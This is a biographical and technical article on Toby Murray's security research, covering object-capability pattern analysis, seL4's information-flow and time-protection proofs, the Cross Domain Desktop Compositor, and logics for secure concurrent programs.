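# Toby Murray: from object-capability security and seL4 to security research at the University of Melbourne

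## Early career in defence research and the Oxford doctorate

Toby Murray is an Australian computer scientist and a professor at the University of Melbourne. He works on computer security, mostly on formal verification, which uses computer-checked mathematical proofs to show that a system meets a stated specification. He has worked longest on specifications for secrecy, which require that a program not let private data reach anyone who lacks the right to it.

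After an honours degree in computer science at the University of Adelaide, Murray worked for the Defence Science and Technology Organisation (DSTO), the Australian government's defence research body, from 2002 to 2006, according to Startup Daily's *Toby Murray*, a short author biography. He then went to Oxford for a doctorate. His thesis is dated Hilary Term 2010 (January to March), and the university awarded the degree in 2011. He had already joined NICTA, Australia's national research institute for computing, and the University of New South Wales, where he was a conjoint senior lecturer, in 2010. He moved to the University of Melbourne in May 2016.

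### DSTO and the Annex project

At DSTO, Murray studied security for pervasive computing, which means computing on many connected devices rather than on one desktop machine. On his Oxford profile page, he gave two reasons why modern software is insecure. Programs have bugs that attackers can exploit, and they run with far more permission than their work requires, so an attacker who takes over a program gains all of its permissions. Formal verification is a remedy for the bugs, and Murray looked to capabilities to address the excess permission.

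A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and gives its holder permission to use it. On an ordinary desktop, a text editor runs with all the permissions of the person who started it, so it could open any of that person's files. In a capability system, the editor starts with no capabilities. If the user gives it a capability to one letter, it can open that letter but cannot even name any other file. Objects can pass capabilities only in messages, and can send messages only to objects they already hold capabilities for, so two groups of objects that start out unconnected stay unconnected.

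DSTO's Annex project had an operating system of this kind, the Annex Capability Kernel. In his doctoral thesis, *Analysing the Security Properties of Object-Capability Patterns* (2010), Murray classed it as a microkernel, along with seL4, the capability-based kernel he would later work on at NICTA. A microkernel keeps the core of the operating system as small as possible and runs most services outside it as ordinary programs. In Annex, every running process is an object with at least one thread of its own. An object can offer several interfaces, or "facets", and a capability gives access to only one of them, so one client might be able to read from an object while another can only write to it.

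Unlike seL4, Annex allowed an object's thread to take on other incoming messages while the object waited for a reply, so a second request could arrive before the first was finished. One of the flaws Murray went on to analyse came from this sort of re-entry.

The doctorate grew fairly directly out of the laboratory. In the acknowledgements, Murray thanked his colleagues Duncan Grove and Chris North most, followed by Dave Munro, Rob Esser, Ed Lowrey and Ken Yiu, for encouraging him to undertake it and helping to make it possible. He also wrote that his old Annex workmates had "greatly influenced" his thinking about capability systems. A John Crampton Travelling Scholarship supported the work. He stayed in touch with defence scientists and has published with them since.

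### Patterns, and how to check them

Capabilities determine which objects can communicate with each other, but finer restrictions need code. Murray's *Analysing Object-Capability Security*, a paper that came before the thesis, gives the example of Alice, an architect, who sends blueprints to Bob, a builder, through a shared file. If both hold full capabilities to the file, Bob can overwrite it with something malicious. So Alice puts two small objects between Bob and the file. One passes on only read requests. The other passes on whatever it receives while an internal switch is on, and Alice keeps the capability that turns the switch off. Bob receives a capability only to the switched object, so he can read the blueprints during the job and Alice can end his access when it is finished.

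An object-capability pattern is a reusable arrangement of trusted objects that enforces a security rule on the untrusted objects around it. The same few patterns had appeared in many systems but had received little formal analysis. The thesis examined how to prove that a pattern enforces its rule whatever the untrusted objects do.

Murray used two tools that his supervisor, Gavin Lowe, had earlier applied to cryptographic protocols: CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a notation for describing components that run side by side and interact through shared events, and FDR, a program that checks CSP models automatically. In Murray's models, an event is a single message, with a sender, a receiver, a type (call or reply) and contents. A trace is a finite sequence of events.

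Murray modelled the trusted objects of a pattern exactly, step by step, and each untrusted object as a process that may do anything the capability rules allow. At any moment, an untrusted object can call any object it holds a capability for, pass along anything it has, accept any incoming message and keep whatever capability arrives with it, or stop. A pattern that remains secure alongside such objects will also remain secure with any real program in their place.

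The security rule becomes a process too, the specification, which can perform every permitted sequence of messages and no others. What FDR then checks is refinement, the relation that holds when everything a concrete system can do is allowed by a more abstract description of it. For the simplest rules this comes down to comparing two sets:

traces(System) ⊆ traces(Specification)

If the inclusion fails, FDR returns a trace of the system that the specification does not allow, which gives the steps of the attack. Murray first tried this check on two untrusted objects with no capabilities to each other, and FDR confirmed that they could never exchange a message.

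FDR can check only finite models, and Murray's first ones had only a handful of objects. To cover systems of any size, he borrowed an idea from Fred Spiessens, who later examined the thesis. Spiessens's Scoll language was the main earlier formalism for analysing patterns. A single untrusted object that holds all of a group's capabilities can do whatever the group could do, so it can replace the group in the model. Results on "data independence" in CSP theory then show how few test cases are needed to cover every possible group.

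Two examples of flaws the method could catch concern the sealer-unsealer pattern, in which a sealer locks a capability into an opaque box and only the matching unsealer can get it out. In the version Murray analysed, the unsealer shares a hidden storage slot with its boxes. When the unsealer is given an object that may be a box, it clears the slot, calls the object, and then checks the slot, where a genuine box will have placed its contents.

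- Concurrent invocation. Alice hands the unsealer a fake. Between the moment it clears the slot and the moment it looks, she calls the genuine box herself on another thread. The box dutifully fills the slot, and the unsealer gives Alice the contents as though the fake had been real. FDR found this in under ten seconds. The designers had written the pattern for a language in which only one object runs at a time, and there the attack is impossible. The lesson is not to carry it over unchanged to a concurrent operating system.

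- Recursive invocation. Here only one object runs at a time, but the fake, when the unsealer calls it, calls the unsealer back and has it open the genuine box. That inner call leaves the contents in the slot, and the outer call finds them there. The repair is to clear the slot after reading it as well as before. With that change the check passed, though only for a single level of recursion. Murray suspected that deeper recursion would do no harm and left the proof for later.

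David Wagner had already described the recursive flaw, and Murray chose that implementation as a test because he knew it contained the flaw. The test was still fair, since an expert had written the code and readers had missed the flaw in a published document for months. By Murray's account, this was the first time anyone had automatically detected a vulnerability of this type in a capability pattern.

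### Secrets and the data diode

Rules such as "this message must never occur" do not capture secrecy. Suppose a program holds a secret number and writes to a public screen. It runs twice, and the only change is that the secret is 7 the first time and 9 the second. If the screen shows "done" both times, somebody watching it learns nothing about the secret. If the program also prints 1 when the secret is greater than 8 and 0 otherwise, the first run prints 0 and the second prints 1. The program has not printed its secret, but somebody watching the screen can tell whether it is greater than 8.

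Noninterference is the formal version of the requirement that the second program breaks. Two runs that differ only in their secrets must look the same to the observer, for every pair of secrets and not just for 7 and 9.

A third program counts up to its secret before it prints "done". The screen is the same in both runs, but the run with 9 takes slightly longer, which an observer with a good clock could detect. The timing is a covert channel, a mechanism that passes information even though it wasn't meant for communication. The program violates noninterference only if the definition of "what the observer sees" includes the time.

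Chapter 5 of the thesis, probably its most original part, applies this idea to a data diode, a pattern that sits between two untrusted objects called Low and High. Low handles ordinary data and High handles classified data. Low should be able to send data to High, but nothing should flow back. In the implementation, which Murray took from earlier work by Mark Miller, the diode stores one item. Low holds a capability to the write facet, which replaces the item, and High holds a capability to the read facet, which returns it. The diode accepts only data, not capabilities, because a capability passed through it could connect High to Low directly.

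Murray first checked the overt route, and FDR confirmed that Low can never receive a message containing classified data. For covert routes he needed noninterference, stated in terms of actions, which requires that two runs differing only in what High does look the same to Low.

Read literally, that definition makes every pattern fail when objects can do anything. Low may or may not call itself at any moment, so the model contains a run in which High calls itself and then Low does too, and another in which High does nothing and Low refuses to make its call. Comparing the two runs suggests that High influenced Low, since Low behaved differently when High acted. But no message passed between them, and no diode could have prevented the difference in Low's behaviour.

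Murray's answer was to assume that objects influence each other only overtly, through the messages they send and receive. In CSP terms, an object must make its free choices the same way whenever it has taken part in the same sequence of messages. The system is then secure if noninterference holds for every way of replacing its objects with deterministic versions. There are far too many replacements to test one by one, so he proved that a single check on the original system gives the same result. The check compares pairs of runs and ignores a difference if it could arise only from some object behaving inconsistently. Lowe devised the basic structure of this check.

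It failed when applied to the diode. The counterexample compares two runs. In the first, Low calls the write facet at the outset and the diode accepts. In the second, High has just called the read facet, and the diode refuses Low's write because it handles only one request at a time and is still busy. High can therefore signal to Low by choosing whether to read, and Low detects the signal by trying to write.

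Murray preferred to be conservative and treated the leak as real, though one could reasonably object that Low could not see the refusal in some systems. In those systems, a sender waits until the receiver is ready to take its message, and cannot tell that it is waiting. The original diode does pass a weaker version of the check that ignores refusals.

He repaired it by putting a small forwarding object in front of each facet. Low and High now call separate forwarders, which pass their requests on to the diode. Low's forwarder can still accept Low's call while High's forwarder is busy with High. With this change the check passed. Murray then extended the result to any number of high and low objects and any data, which took four runs of FDR. The largest run examined about 6.3 million pairs of states and finished in under four minutes on a desktop PC.

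Even with the repair, Low's forwarder may have to wait briefly while the diode handles a read. The model assumes there are no clocks, so nothing in it can detect the wait, but something on a real machine might. Murray explicitly said that the work does not cover objects with access to a shared clock. For the same reason, it does not cover the third program above, which counts to its secret.

Murray and Lowe published part of this work as *Analysing the Information Flow Properties of Object−Capability Patterns* (2010), in the proceedings of a 2009 workshop on formal aspects of security. An earlier joint paper for a 2008 verification workshop dealt with the underlying theory of refinement and nondeterminism.

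### What refinement checking cannot test

The last third of the thesis is largely about where the method stops working, and there the results are proofs of impossibility.

A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, for example that a trusted object replies to its caller, whereas the properties discussed so far require that something never happens. Liveness properties usually make sense only under a fairness assumption, roughly that an event that is possible again and again will eventually occur. Murray proved that no refinement check, in any of the standard CSP models FDR might support, can express "this event eventually occurs, assuming fairness".

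The argument adapts one by Bill Roscoe, the thesis's other examiner. It uses a series of processes B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, where Bₖ may withhold the event b for its first k steps but must offer it from then on. Under fairness, b eventually occurs in every one of them. Another process, B*, may withhold b for ever, so it lacks this property. A refinement check that distinguished B* from the others would have to fail on B*, and in the relevant cases a failure always rests on some finite piece of behaviour. But Bₖ can also perform any finite piece of B*'s behaviour once k is large enough. The check would then fail on that Bₖ as well, even though Bₖ has the property, so no such check exists.

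The remaining option is to test conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for liveness. The property holds if the test passes, but a failure is inconclusive. Murray got useful results this way for one pattern but thought it unclear how well the approach would work for others.

The same obstacle appears with causation. Murray defined an object's authority as the effects it can cause, where an object causes an effect if the effect is present when the object acts and absent when it does not. For deterministic systems, at most two refinement checks usually settle whether an object causes a given safety effect. For nondeterministic systems, he proved that refinement checks cannot answer even very simple questions about causation. In his example, Bob will call Emma as soon as anyone calls Bob. Alice calls Bob, while Dave repeatedly chooses between calling Carol and calling Bob. Bob's call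 to Emma can depend entirely on Alice if Dave may go on choosing Carol for ever, but it does not depend on her at all if Dave must eventually call Bob. The two cases differ only in an infinite run, so a refinement check cannot distinguish them.

Another limitation is that Murray wrote his CSP models by hand, so a successful check of the data diode model does not guarantee anything about C code that implements the diode. He suggested translating source code into CSP automatically, and called the analysis of source code "perhaps the most interesting area for future work".

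## The proof that seL4 enforces information flow

At NICTA, Murray worked on seL4, a capability-based microkernel like Annex. seL4 was already well known for a proof. Its code, under ten thousand lines of C, manages memory, runs threads and passes messages between programs. The kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so one mistake in it can defeat the protections of all the software that runs on it.

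In 2009, a NICTA team proved that seL4 is functionally correct. They wrote an abstract specification of what each system call should do, and proved by refinement that the C code never does anything the specification does not allow. They wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step by computer. Gerwin Klein was first author of the paper, with twelve co-authors including Gernot Heiser, Kevin Elphinstone, June Andronick and Thomas Sewell. Murray was not one of them, according to the publication list in *The seL4 verification project* by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. He worked on the security proofs that came later.

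### Why a correct kernel can leak

The 2009 proof rules out crashes and many other bugs, but it does not show that seL4 keeps secrets. If the specification permits a leak, correct code can contain one. In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) give the example of a random-number generator whose specification requires only that it return some integer. Code that returns the value of a secret integer variable meets that specification.

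seL4's original specification left similar choices open. For instance, it let the scheduler pick any thread that was ready to run, so a scheduler whose choice depended on somebody's secret would still have counted as correct.

### The policy and the theorem

The information-flow proof starts from a policy. Whoever configures the system divides it into partitions, each with its own programs and memory, and draws an arrow from one partition to another wherever information may flow. Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019), in *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, describe a typical case. A web server passes secrets to an encryption component, which passes the encrypted text to the network:

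server ⇝ encryption ⇝ network

There is no arrow from the server to the network. Plain noninterference would be too strict here, because what the network receives depends on the server's secrets. seL4's theorem uses a variant, intransitive noninterference, under which the server can affect the network only through the encryption component. The kernel proof does not address whether that component encrypts properly.

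Half of the work was already done. In 2011 Sewell, with Simon Winwood, Peter Gammie, Murray, Andronick and Klein, published a proof that seL4 enforces integrity. They grouped the kernel's many kinds of capability into a few classes of access, such as reading and writing. They proved that while a partition runs, the kernel changes only what the policy lets that partition change, and that no partition can acquire more authority than the policy gives it.

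Confidentiality concerns reading, and is harder to prove because the proof must compare two runs. Murray, Daniel Matichuk, Matthew Brassil, Gammie and Klein worked out the method in a 2012 paper on noninterference for operating-system kernels. They reduced a claim about whole runs to one about single steps, which they could check one piece of the kernel at a time.

Write s ~p t when the states s and t look the same to partition p, and let q be the partition now running. One step takes s to s′ in the first run, and t to t′ in the second. Slightly simplified, each step must satisfy this condition:

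if s ~p t, and also s ~q t whenever q ⇝ p, then s′ ~p t′

If the policy has no arrow from q to p, the integrity theorem shows that the step cannot change anything p sees in either run, so the two runs still look the same to p. The proof needs new work only where q may send to p. There it must show that whatever reaches p depends only on the views of p and q. For example, when q makes a system call, the kernel must not read a third partition's memory to determine the result. If every step satisfies the condition, so does a run of any length.

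The condition also requires the schedule to be the same in both runs. The scheduler affects every partition, so a partition that could influence it could signal to all the others. seL4's ordinary scheduler works by priority, and a high-priority thread can delay other threads by remaining runnable. The team's main change to the kernel was therefore to add a scheduler that gives each partition a fixed slice of time in rotation, with a second scheduler choosing among the threads inside each partition.

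### Getting down to the C code

Proving the theorem for the abstract specification would not have been enough, because code can leak even when it refines a specification that satisfies noninterference, as with the random-number generator. The team therefore removed from the specification every free choice whose outcome a partition could observe. For example, the specification now had to fix which ready thread the scheduler would pick, where before it had allowed any of them.

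Once the specification leaves no observable behaviour undetermined, each starting state leads to one observable result. Because the C code refines the specification, it must produce the same result. So if two runs of the specification look the same to a partition, the corresponding runs of the code do too.

Rewriting the specification risked invalidating the existing proofs about it. Matichuk and Murray addressed this in another 2012 paper, using what they called extensible specifications. A single text can serve as the original, looser specification or, with extra detail filled in, as the deterministic one. Anything proved about the looser version automatically holds for the deterministic one. Matichuk was Murray's doctoral student and finished a thesis on automating large proofs in 2018.

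The full result appeared in May 2013 as *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, with Murray as first author and Matichuk, Brassil, Gammie, Timothy Bourke, Sean Seefried, Corey Lewis, Xin Gao and Klein as co-authors. The proof covers the 8,830 lines of C that implement the kernel. Trustworthy Systems describe it as the first source-level proof of information flow security for a general-purpose kernel. Murray and van Oorschot report in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (2018) that the work took 3.5 person-years and ended in November 2012. That is little effort for a theorem of this kind, but only because the work could build on the integrity and correctness proofs. By 2023 seL4's proofs totalled well over a million lines.

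Murray also led NICTA's side of a project with the American company Galois to build a separation kernel platform on seL4. The basic purpose of such a platform is to keep partitions separate from each other.

### The assumptions

The 2013 theorem holds only under certain conditions:

- The hardware behaves as the model describes.
- The compiler translates the C correctly. Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein largely removed this assumption in separate work, by checking the compiled program against the C. That check now covers 32-bit ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors.
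- The small amount of assembly code is correct, and so is the boot code, which has to set the system up in line with the policy.
- The kernel does not deliver device interrupts to programs. seL4 does not isolate one partition's interrupts from another's, so drivers must keep asking their devices whether anything has happened.
- Observers cannot measure time.

One of the gaps turned out to be real. Murray and his co-authors had warned that the proof might miss a channel through hardware state that the kernel never reads. Their example was a careless port to a new processor with extra registers, which the kernel might fail to clear when it switched partitions. Within a month of their writing this, their colleague Anna Lyons found such a channel on ARMv6, the platform the proof covered. The processor keeps a small piece of state for a pair of instructions that coordinate access to memory, and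 seL4 did not clear it on a switch. One thread could conceivably have used that state to signal to another.

Critics of formal verification have long objected that its proofs rest on too many assumptions for anyone to examine. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a version of this argument in 1979. Murray addressed it in the 2018 paper with Paul van Oorschot, a security researcher at Carleton University in Canada, and conceded much of it.

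Murray and van Oorschot begin by noting that a proof is about a model of a system, so it cannot establish that the deployed system is secure, and an attack on that system cannot refute the proof if it is sound. Rowhammer attacks, for example, change a memory cell by repeatedly accessing its neighbours. The theorem about seL4's model still holds, but the model assumes that only a write to a cell can change it. They compare lists of assumptions to the small print of an insurance policy, and doubt that non-experts can read them. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand the 2009 theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. Meanwhile, a search in February 2018 found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free".

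They also make a less familiar argument about what they call side effects, the changes people make to a system, or to how others may use it, so that a proof will succeed. Ideally these would be the same changes that stop real attacks, but nobody knows how far the two overlap, and some side effects may do harm. For example, the fixed partition schedule, which the team added to close channels through stored data, might open certain timing channels.

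The ban on interrupts is awkward for seL4 because many systems have components from trusted authors and need the kernel to isolate memory but not interrupts. A variant of the theorem would probably cover these systems, but nobody had proved one when the paper appeared, so strictly speaking they had no information-flow theorem.

The paper defends proofs by quoting Klein's view that the 2009 result took 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation" and left people to examine whatever remained. The Lyons episode supports him fairly well, because the team had written down where a leak might be, and she found one there. Within months the team began another proof, using a detailed model of the ARM instruction set, to look for other state that the kernel should clear. They finished it and connected it to the kernel proof, but it was still unpublished in 2018.

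Murray and van Oorschot expected a proof to keep some value when one of its assumptions fails, but they knew of no way to measure how much. In Lyons's case the loss looks small, because the fix was to clear one more item on a switch. Hardware that leaks information through timing is a much bigger problem.

The proof also leaves a gap between the abstract specification and what programmers take it to mean. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, points out that nobody has yet proved that this specification matches the reference manual's descriptions of system calls. His group has nearly finished such proofs for a few cases.

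### From NICTA to Data61

In 2015 and 2016, NICTA merged with part of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, to form Data61, and Trustworthy Systems became part of Data61. Murray kept a position there after he moved to Melbourne, and his 2018 and 2019 papers list both affiliations. His profile page for the group lists him as the leader of its information-flow work and a lecturer at Melbourne. By the 2023 paper, he listed only Melbourne. The group is now at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), where Heiser works. Klein has moved to Proofcraft, a verification company.

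The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave its 2022 Software System Award to the seL4 team. It named Murray and the thirteen people who wrote the 2009 paper, so the award was not for the information-flow proof in particular.

### Time protection

Timing is the largest exclusion in the 2013 theorem. In a 2011 workshop paper, Murray, Klein and others had considered a proof about timing infeasible. In 2014 Murray, David Cock, Qian Ge and Heiser published measurements of some of seL4's timing channels.

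The most important channels here come from hardware that speeds up programs, such as caches, which hold copies of recently used memory. Suppose a spy and a Trojan (a hostile program with access to secrets) take turns on one processor. The spy fills the cache with its own data. The Trojan then runs and pushes some of that data out by reading its own memory. When the spy runs again, it times each access to its data. The slow accesses show which parts of the cache the Trojan used. By choosing which parts to use, the Trojan can encode a secret without either program sending a message or accessing the other's memory.

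*Time Protection* (Ge 2018) presented a design to stop this, with an implementation in seL4. Ge worked on it with Heiser, Yuval Yarom and Tom Chothia. The kernel divides the large caches between partitions by choosing which memory each partition receives. It cannot divide the small caches and predictors inside a processor core, so it resets them at every switch between partitions. Resetting takes longer if the last partition wrote a lot of data. That delay could leak information, so the kernel waits until a fixed time before it starts the next partition. Each partition also gets its own copy of the kernel. The design worked as far as the hardware allowed, but the x86 and Arm processors Ge tested had no way to reset some of their internal state.

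Could anyone prove that it works? Processor makers do not publish exactly how long each instruction takes, and the time can vary enormously with the state of the hardware. Heiser and colleagues argued in 2019 that a proof does not need this information. It needs only to identify the hardware state on which the time depends:

elapsed time = f(hardware state)

The proof treats f as a fixed but unspecified function. Whatever f is, it gives the same time in two runs if the state that affects a partition's speed is the same in both. The clock then becomes part of the partition's view, and the existing noninterference method applies to it. For an ordinary instruction or a system call, the proof must show that the relevant hardware state belongs to the running partition or that the kernel has reset it. For a switch between partitions, it must show that the kernel waits long enough.

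The Australian Research Council had awarded Heiser, Murray and Klein a grant in November 2018 to fund this work from 2019 to 2021, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection*.

The 2019 paper made the remaining task sound easier than it was by describing its approach as reducing timing to a solved problem. Buckley and colleagues, who included all three of that paper's authors, called making the link formal "highly non-trivial". A cache's state depends on the order in which a program accesses memory, and processors reorder instructions in ways their makers do not disclose. Scott Buckley and Robert Sison, the joint lead authors, avoided this problem by tracking only the set of addresses that the kernel might access, so their proof covers every possible order of access within that set.

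Their main theorem, checked in Isabelle/HOL, concerns a kernel model that tracks which addresses are touched and keeps secrets in the ordinary sense. If those addresses all lie within the running partition's share of memory, and every switch resets the hardware and waits correctly, the model still keeps secrets when caches and a clock are added. The theorem covers one processor core without hardware multithreading, and partitions that may not communicate at all.

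The attempt also exposed a flaw in the earlier design. Ge's version was meant to put some shared kernel data into a known cache state by reading all of it at each switch. Buckley and colleagues concluded that ordinary reads cannot guarantee this unless one knows the cache's rule for discarding data.

They tested the revised kernel on a RISC-V processor to which researchers at ETH Zurich had added an instruction that resets the state inside the core. The Trojan sent a 1 by making a particular system call and a 0 by doing nothing, while the spy timed the same call. With one shared copy of the kernel, the channel carried 9.6 thousandths of a bit, against a noise level of 0.1 thousandths. With separate copies, the measurement fell to the noise level. Such a test can show only that this attack fails, so the group still wants the proof.

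In 2023 the theorem did not yet apply to seL4, because the team had not shown that seL4 met the theorem's conditions. Work stopped when the Australian grant ran out, and resumed in 2025 with money from Germany's Cyberagentur, a government agency that funds security research. In *Where are we with Time Protection?*, a talk to the seL4 Summit in September, Sison (2026) explained why the first plan had failed. Many of the old proofs rely on parts of the kernel changing nothing, but recording each touched address counts as a change. After many repairs, more than 685 breakages remained.

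Sison's group now fixes the permitted set of addresses in advance, and aims to prove that the kernel's references never point outside it. In *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (2025), Thomas Liang, an honours student at UNSW, tested a method for extending the proof towards the C code, using a small part of the kernel. As of September 2026, the proof for the abstract specification was still in progress. The next step is to cover the C code, and then partitions that are allowed to send data in only one direction. There, the receiver can signal back to the sender through the cache even by just reading shared memory.

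## Proving and testing software security at Melbourne

The seL4 proof assumes that programs running on the kernel may be hostile, and shows that the kernel keeps them apart. It does not help much when a single program has to handle data from several networks and send each item to the right one. Much of Murray's research at Melbourne has been about such programs, and it grew out of a device that defence scientists invented.

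### The Cross Domain Desktop Compositor

Defence analysts often need classified files and the public internet at the same time, on unconnected networks. A switch can move one keyboard, mouse and monitor between computers, but the analyst then sees only one network at a time. Virtualisation software can show all the networks together, but it typically relies on millions of lines of unverified code, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Cross Domain Desktop Compositor*.

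The compositor keeps the computers physically separate and combines only their video signals. Each computer includes the positions of its windows in its own signal, and trusted hardware uses them to assemble a single picture. No network stores or transmits the combined picture. A bar at the top of the screen shows which computer receives the user's typing, and the user can switch to another computer by clicking on its window.

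Mark Beaumont conceived the device at the Defence Science and Technology (DST) Group, DSTO's successor, and first built it from hardware alone. *The Cross Domain Desktop Compositor* (Beaumont, McCarthy and Murray, 2016) described a version that needed no trusted software. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2021), Beaumont and Murray then redesigned the device to include trusted software, which made it more flexible. The software runs on seL4 and determines where each keypress and click goes.

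Kevin Elphinstone of UNSW led the software team and Beaumont the hardware team. Murray's job, with Robert Sison and Kai Engelhardt, was to prove the design secure. Murray recalled in the University of Melbourne's *New data security technology recognised by Eureka Prize* that in 2015 there was no method even for defining what security would mean for this software.

The compositor won two national iAwards in 2017 and the Defence Science and Technology Eureka Prize for Outstanding Science in Safeguarding Australia in 2021. The Australian Museum credits the entry to the University of Melbourne, DST Group, UNSW and CSIRO's Data61 on its *Research & Innovation* page. When it won the Eureka Prize, the device was still being developed into a prototype, and Defence expected a production-ready version in the first half of 2022.

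### Why concurrent programs are hard to prove secure

The compositor's software has three main components. An input driver puts keypresses and mouse events into a buffer, a switch takes them out and delivers them, and an overlay driver signals to the switch what the user has clicked on. The three components share memory, and each runs as a thread, a sequence of instructions that the system can interrupt at almost any point to run another thread.

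To see what can go wrong, suppose thread A delivers keypresses and thread B changes the active network. In the real device, the switch does both. The secret network is active, and the user types a letter of a password.

1. A copies the letter from the buffer.
2. Before A checks where to send it, the system interrupts A and runs B, which makes the public network active.
3. A resumes, finds that the public network is active, and sends the letter there.

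Each thread would behave correctly if nothing interrupted it. The leak occurs only if a thread is interrupted between two particular instructions, so ordinary testing could easily miss it. Checking every possible order of events is also impractical, because the number of orders grows exponentially with the number of threads.

Even stating the rule that A broke takes some care. The buffer holds secret letters at some times and public ones at others, so no fixed label will do. In a talk, Murray (2018), in *Concurrent, Compositional Declassification without Reinventing the Wheel*, gave the buffer a label that depends on the program's state. Let d be the network shown on the screen and s the network in the switch's own records, with 0 for public and 1 for secret:

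buffer is public if d = 0, and secret if d = 1

The program also needs a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. The lock protects s and d, which must be equal whenever no thread holds it. A thread that takes the lock may rely on s = d, and must make sure it is true again before releasing the lock.

Thread A now takes the lock, copies the letter, checks s, sends the letter, erases its copy and releases the lock. The only dangerous step is sending to the public network, which A does only if s = 0. Since s = d, d is also 0, so the letter is public. B cannot change either value in the meantime, because A has the lock.

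B must change s and d together, or the condition will be false when it releases the lock. It must also empty the buffer before switching from the secret network to the public one, because a secret letter left there would count as public after the switch. So if B takes the lock before A does, the letter is lost, which is annoying for the user but safe.

Concurrency also makes timing more dangerous, because an observer can use another thread as a clock. In *Proving Confidentiality and Its Preservation Under Compilation for Mixed-Sensitivity Concurrent Programs*, Sison (2020) gives an example in which a thread takes one step longer if a secret is false than if it is true, and then sets a shared flag. If the system interrupts the thread after exactly three steps, the flag is set only if the secret is true, and a second thread can reveal the secret by copying the flag to a public variable. Most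 of Murray's methods take the usual precaution of forbidding a program to branch on a secret, meaning to choose its next instruction according to the secret's value.

### COVERN and its compiler

*COVERN* (Murray, Sison and Engelhardt, 2018) presented the first general logic for proving information flow security of concurrent programs with shared memory. A program logic is a set of rules for deriving facts about a program from its text. COVERN's rules apply to one thread at a time, and a theorem combines the results into a guarantee for the whole program.

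Earlier methods, including one that Murray published in 2016 with Sison, Edward Pierzchalski and Christine Rizkallah, also treated threads separately. Each proof assumed that the other threads would leave certain variables alone, but nobody had fully proved for a real programming language that they would. COVERN gets these assumptions from the locks, as in the example above. The programmer must still supply each variable's label, the variables that each lock protects, and the condition that holds when the lock is free.

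Most of the remaining work is automatic. When Sison proved a version of the compositor's software secure in Isabelle/HOL, the proof needed manual guidance in only a few places, all in the switch.

Sison's theorem is about a model of the three components, written in a small language, with two networks and a buffer that holds one event. It does not cover the C code or the video hardware, so the university overstates the result when it says Murray's team proved "the system to be secure".

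It also relies on users to type secrets only when the screen shows that the secret network is active, and never to encode secrets in their mouse movements, since the mouse can change the active network. There is some evidence that users do the first. In a user study whose abstract appears in the archive of CPS-VO, an online research community, 19 of 21 people behaved securely on the compositor even when that took more effort, though nobody was trying to deceive them.

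Compiling a program can also break a security property that was proved about its source code. The compiler may turn one line into several machine instructions, so another thread can run partway through it. It may also keep a copy of a shared value in a register after another thread has changed the original, or create a timing leak by speeding up one branch of the program.

*Verifying that a compiler preserves concurrent value-dependent information-flow security* (Sison and Murray, 2019) presented a compiler designed to avoid these problems, with a proof that if the source program doesn't leak secrets, neither does the compiled one. It was the first compiler with such a proof for concurrent programs that reuse the same memory for secret and public data. The compiler tracks what each register contains, and stops using a register's copy of a variable when the thread releases the lock that protects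 the variable. Sison's thesis extended the proof to whole programs.

In return, the programmer must add locks around otherwise unprotected reads of shared variables, and the source must not branch on secrets. Sison ran the compiler on the compositor model, and the security theorem for the output followed with little further work. However, the output is in a simplified assembly language, so it could not be installed on the device.

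### From a small language to C

COVERN's language had no pointers or arrays, which rules out most real C programs. Gidon Ernst, a former postdoc of Murray's, and Murray dealt with this in 2019 in SecCSL (Security Concurrent Separation Logic). Separation logic describes memory as pieces that do not overlap, so a proof about one piece does not have to mention the others. SecCSL adds statements about secrecy, such as:

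e :: low

This means the observer may know the value of e. Formally, it compares two runs, as noninterference does, and requires e to have the same value in both.

These statements can also depend on the program's state. Suppose two threads share a record with a data field and a flag that shows whether the data is classified. The lock's condition can require the data to be low unless the flag is on. A thread that checks that the flag is off before printing the data is then secure, and a thread that turns the flag off must replace any classified data before it releases the lock.

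Ernst and Murray built a tool, SecC, that applies the logic automatically to a subset of C. It checked standard benchmark problems in a few milliseconds each and also verified a variant of the compositor example. COVERN proofs had required a proof assistant, while SecC users write annotations in the C code to specify what each function expects and guarantees, and what is true of the shared memory when each lock is free. Writing these annotations still takes considerable effort, but it is closer to what ordinary programmers do.

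### Releasing secrets on purpose

Noninterference is too strict for many useful programs. For example, a login screen that rejects a wrong guess reveals something about the password. Declassification is the deliberate release of some secret information under a stated policy. Murray listed the lack of it as one of COVERN's drawbacks.

*VERONICA* (Schoepe, Murray and Sabelfeld, 2020) presented a logic that allows programs to release secret data under specified conditions. In its main example, four threads pass data through a shared buffer, and one of them may release secret data only if the data passes a signature check. COVERN could not express this policy. VERONICA can also handle some programs that branch on secrets.

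The main idea is to prove facts about the program's behaviour separately from its security, whereas COVERN mixed the two kinds of reasoning. The programmer attaches to each statement a fact that should be true whenever the statement runs, and proves these facts by any standard method for concurrent programs. The security rules can then use them. In the example, the fact attached to the release is that the signature check succeeded, which is what the policy requires.

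So the programmer has to supply a policy and many annotations, although a prototype can suggest some of them. VERONICA also guarantees less than COVERN about timing, because it assumes that the attacker cannot measure time and that threads run in a fixed order that everyone knows.

Schoepe and his co-authors point out another weakness, which is that permitted releases can reveal forbidden information. Suppose a program may release the day and month of someone's birth but not the year. It releases the day if the person was born after 2000, and the month otherwise. Both releases obey a simple version of the policy, but anyone who sees which one happened learns whether the person was born after 2000. They proved a stronger guarantee that rules this out for programs that do not branch on forbidden secrets.

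*Assume but Verify* (2023), by Murray, Ernst, Mukesh Tiwari and David Naumann, brought declassification policies to concurrent C programs. SecC already let programmers write "assume" statements, which mark a value as known to the observer from that point on. But nothing connected these statements to a policy, so a careless one could release anything.

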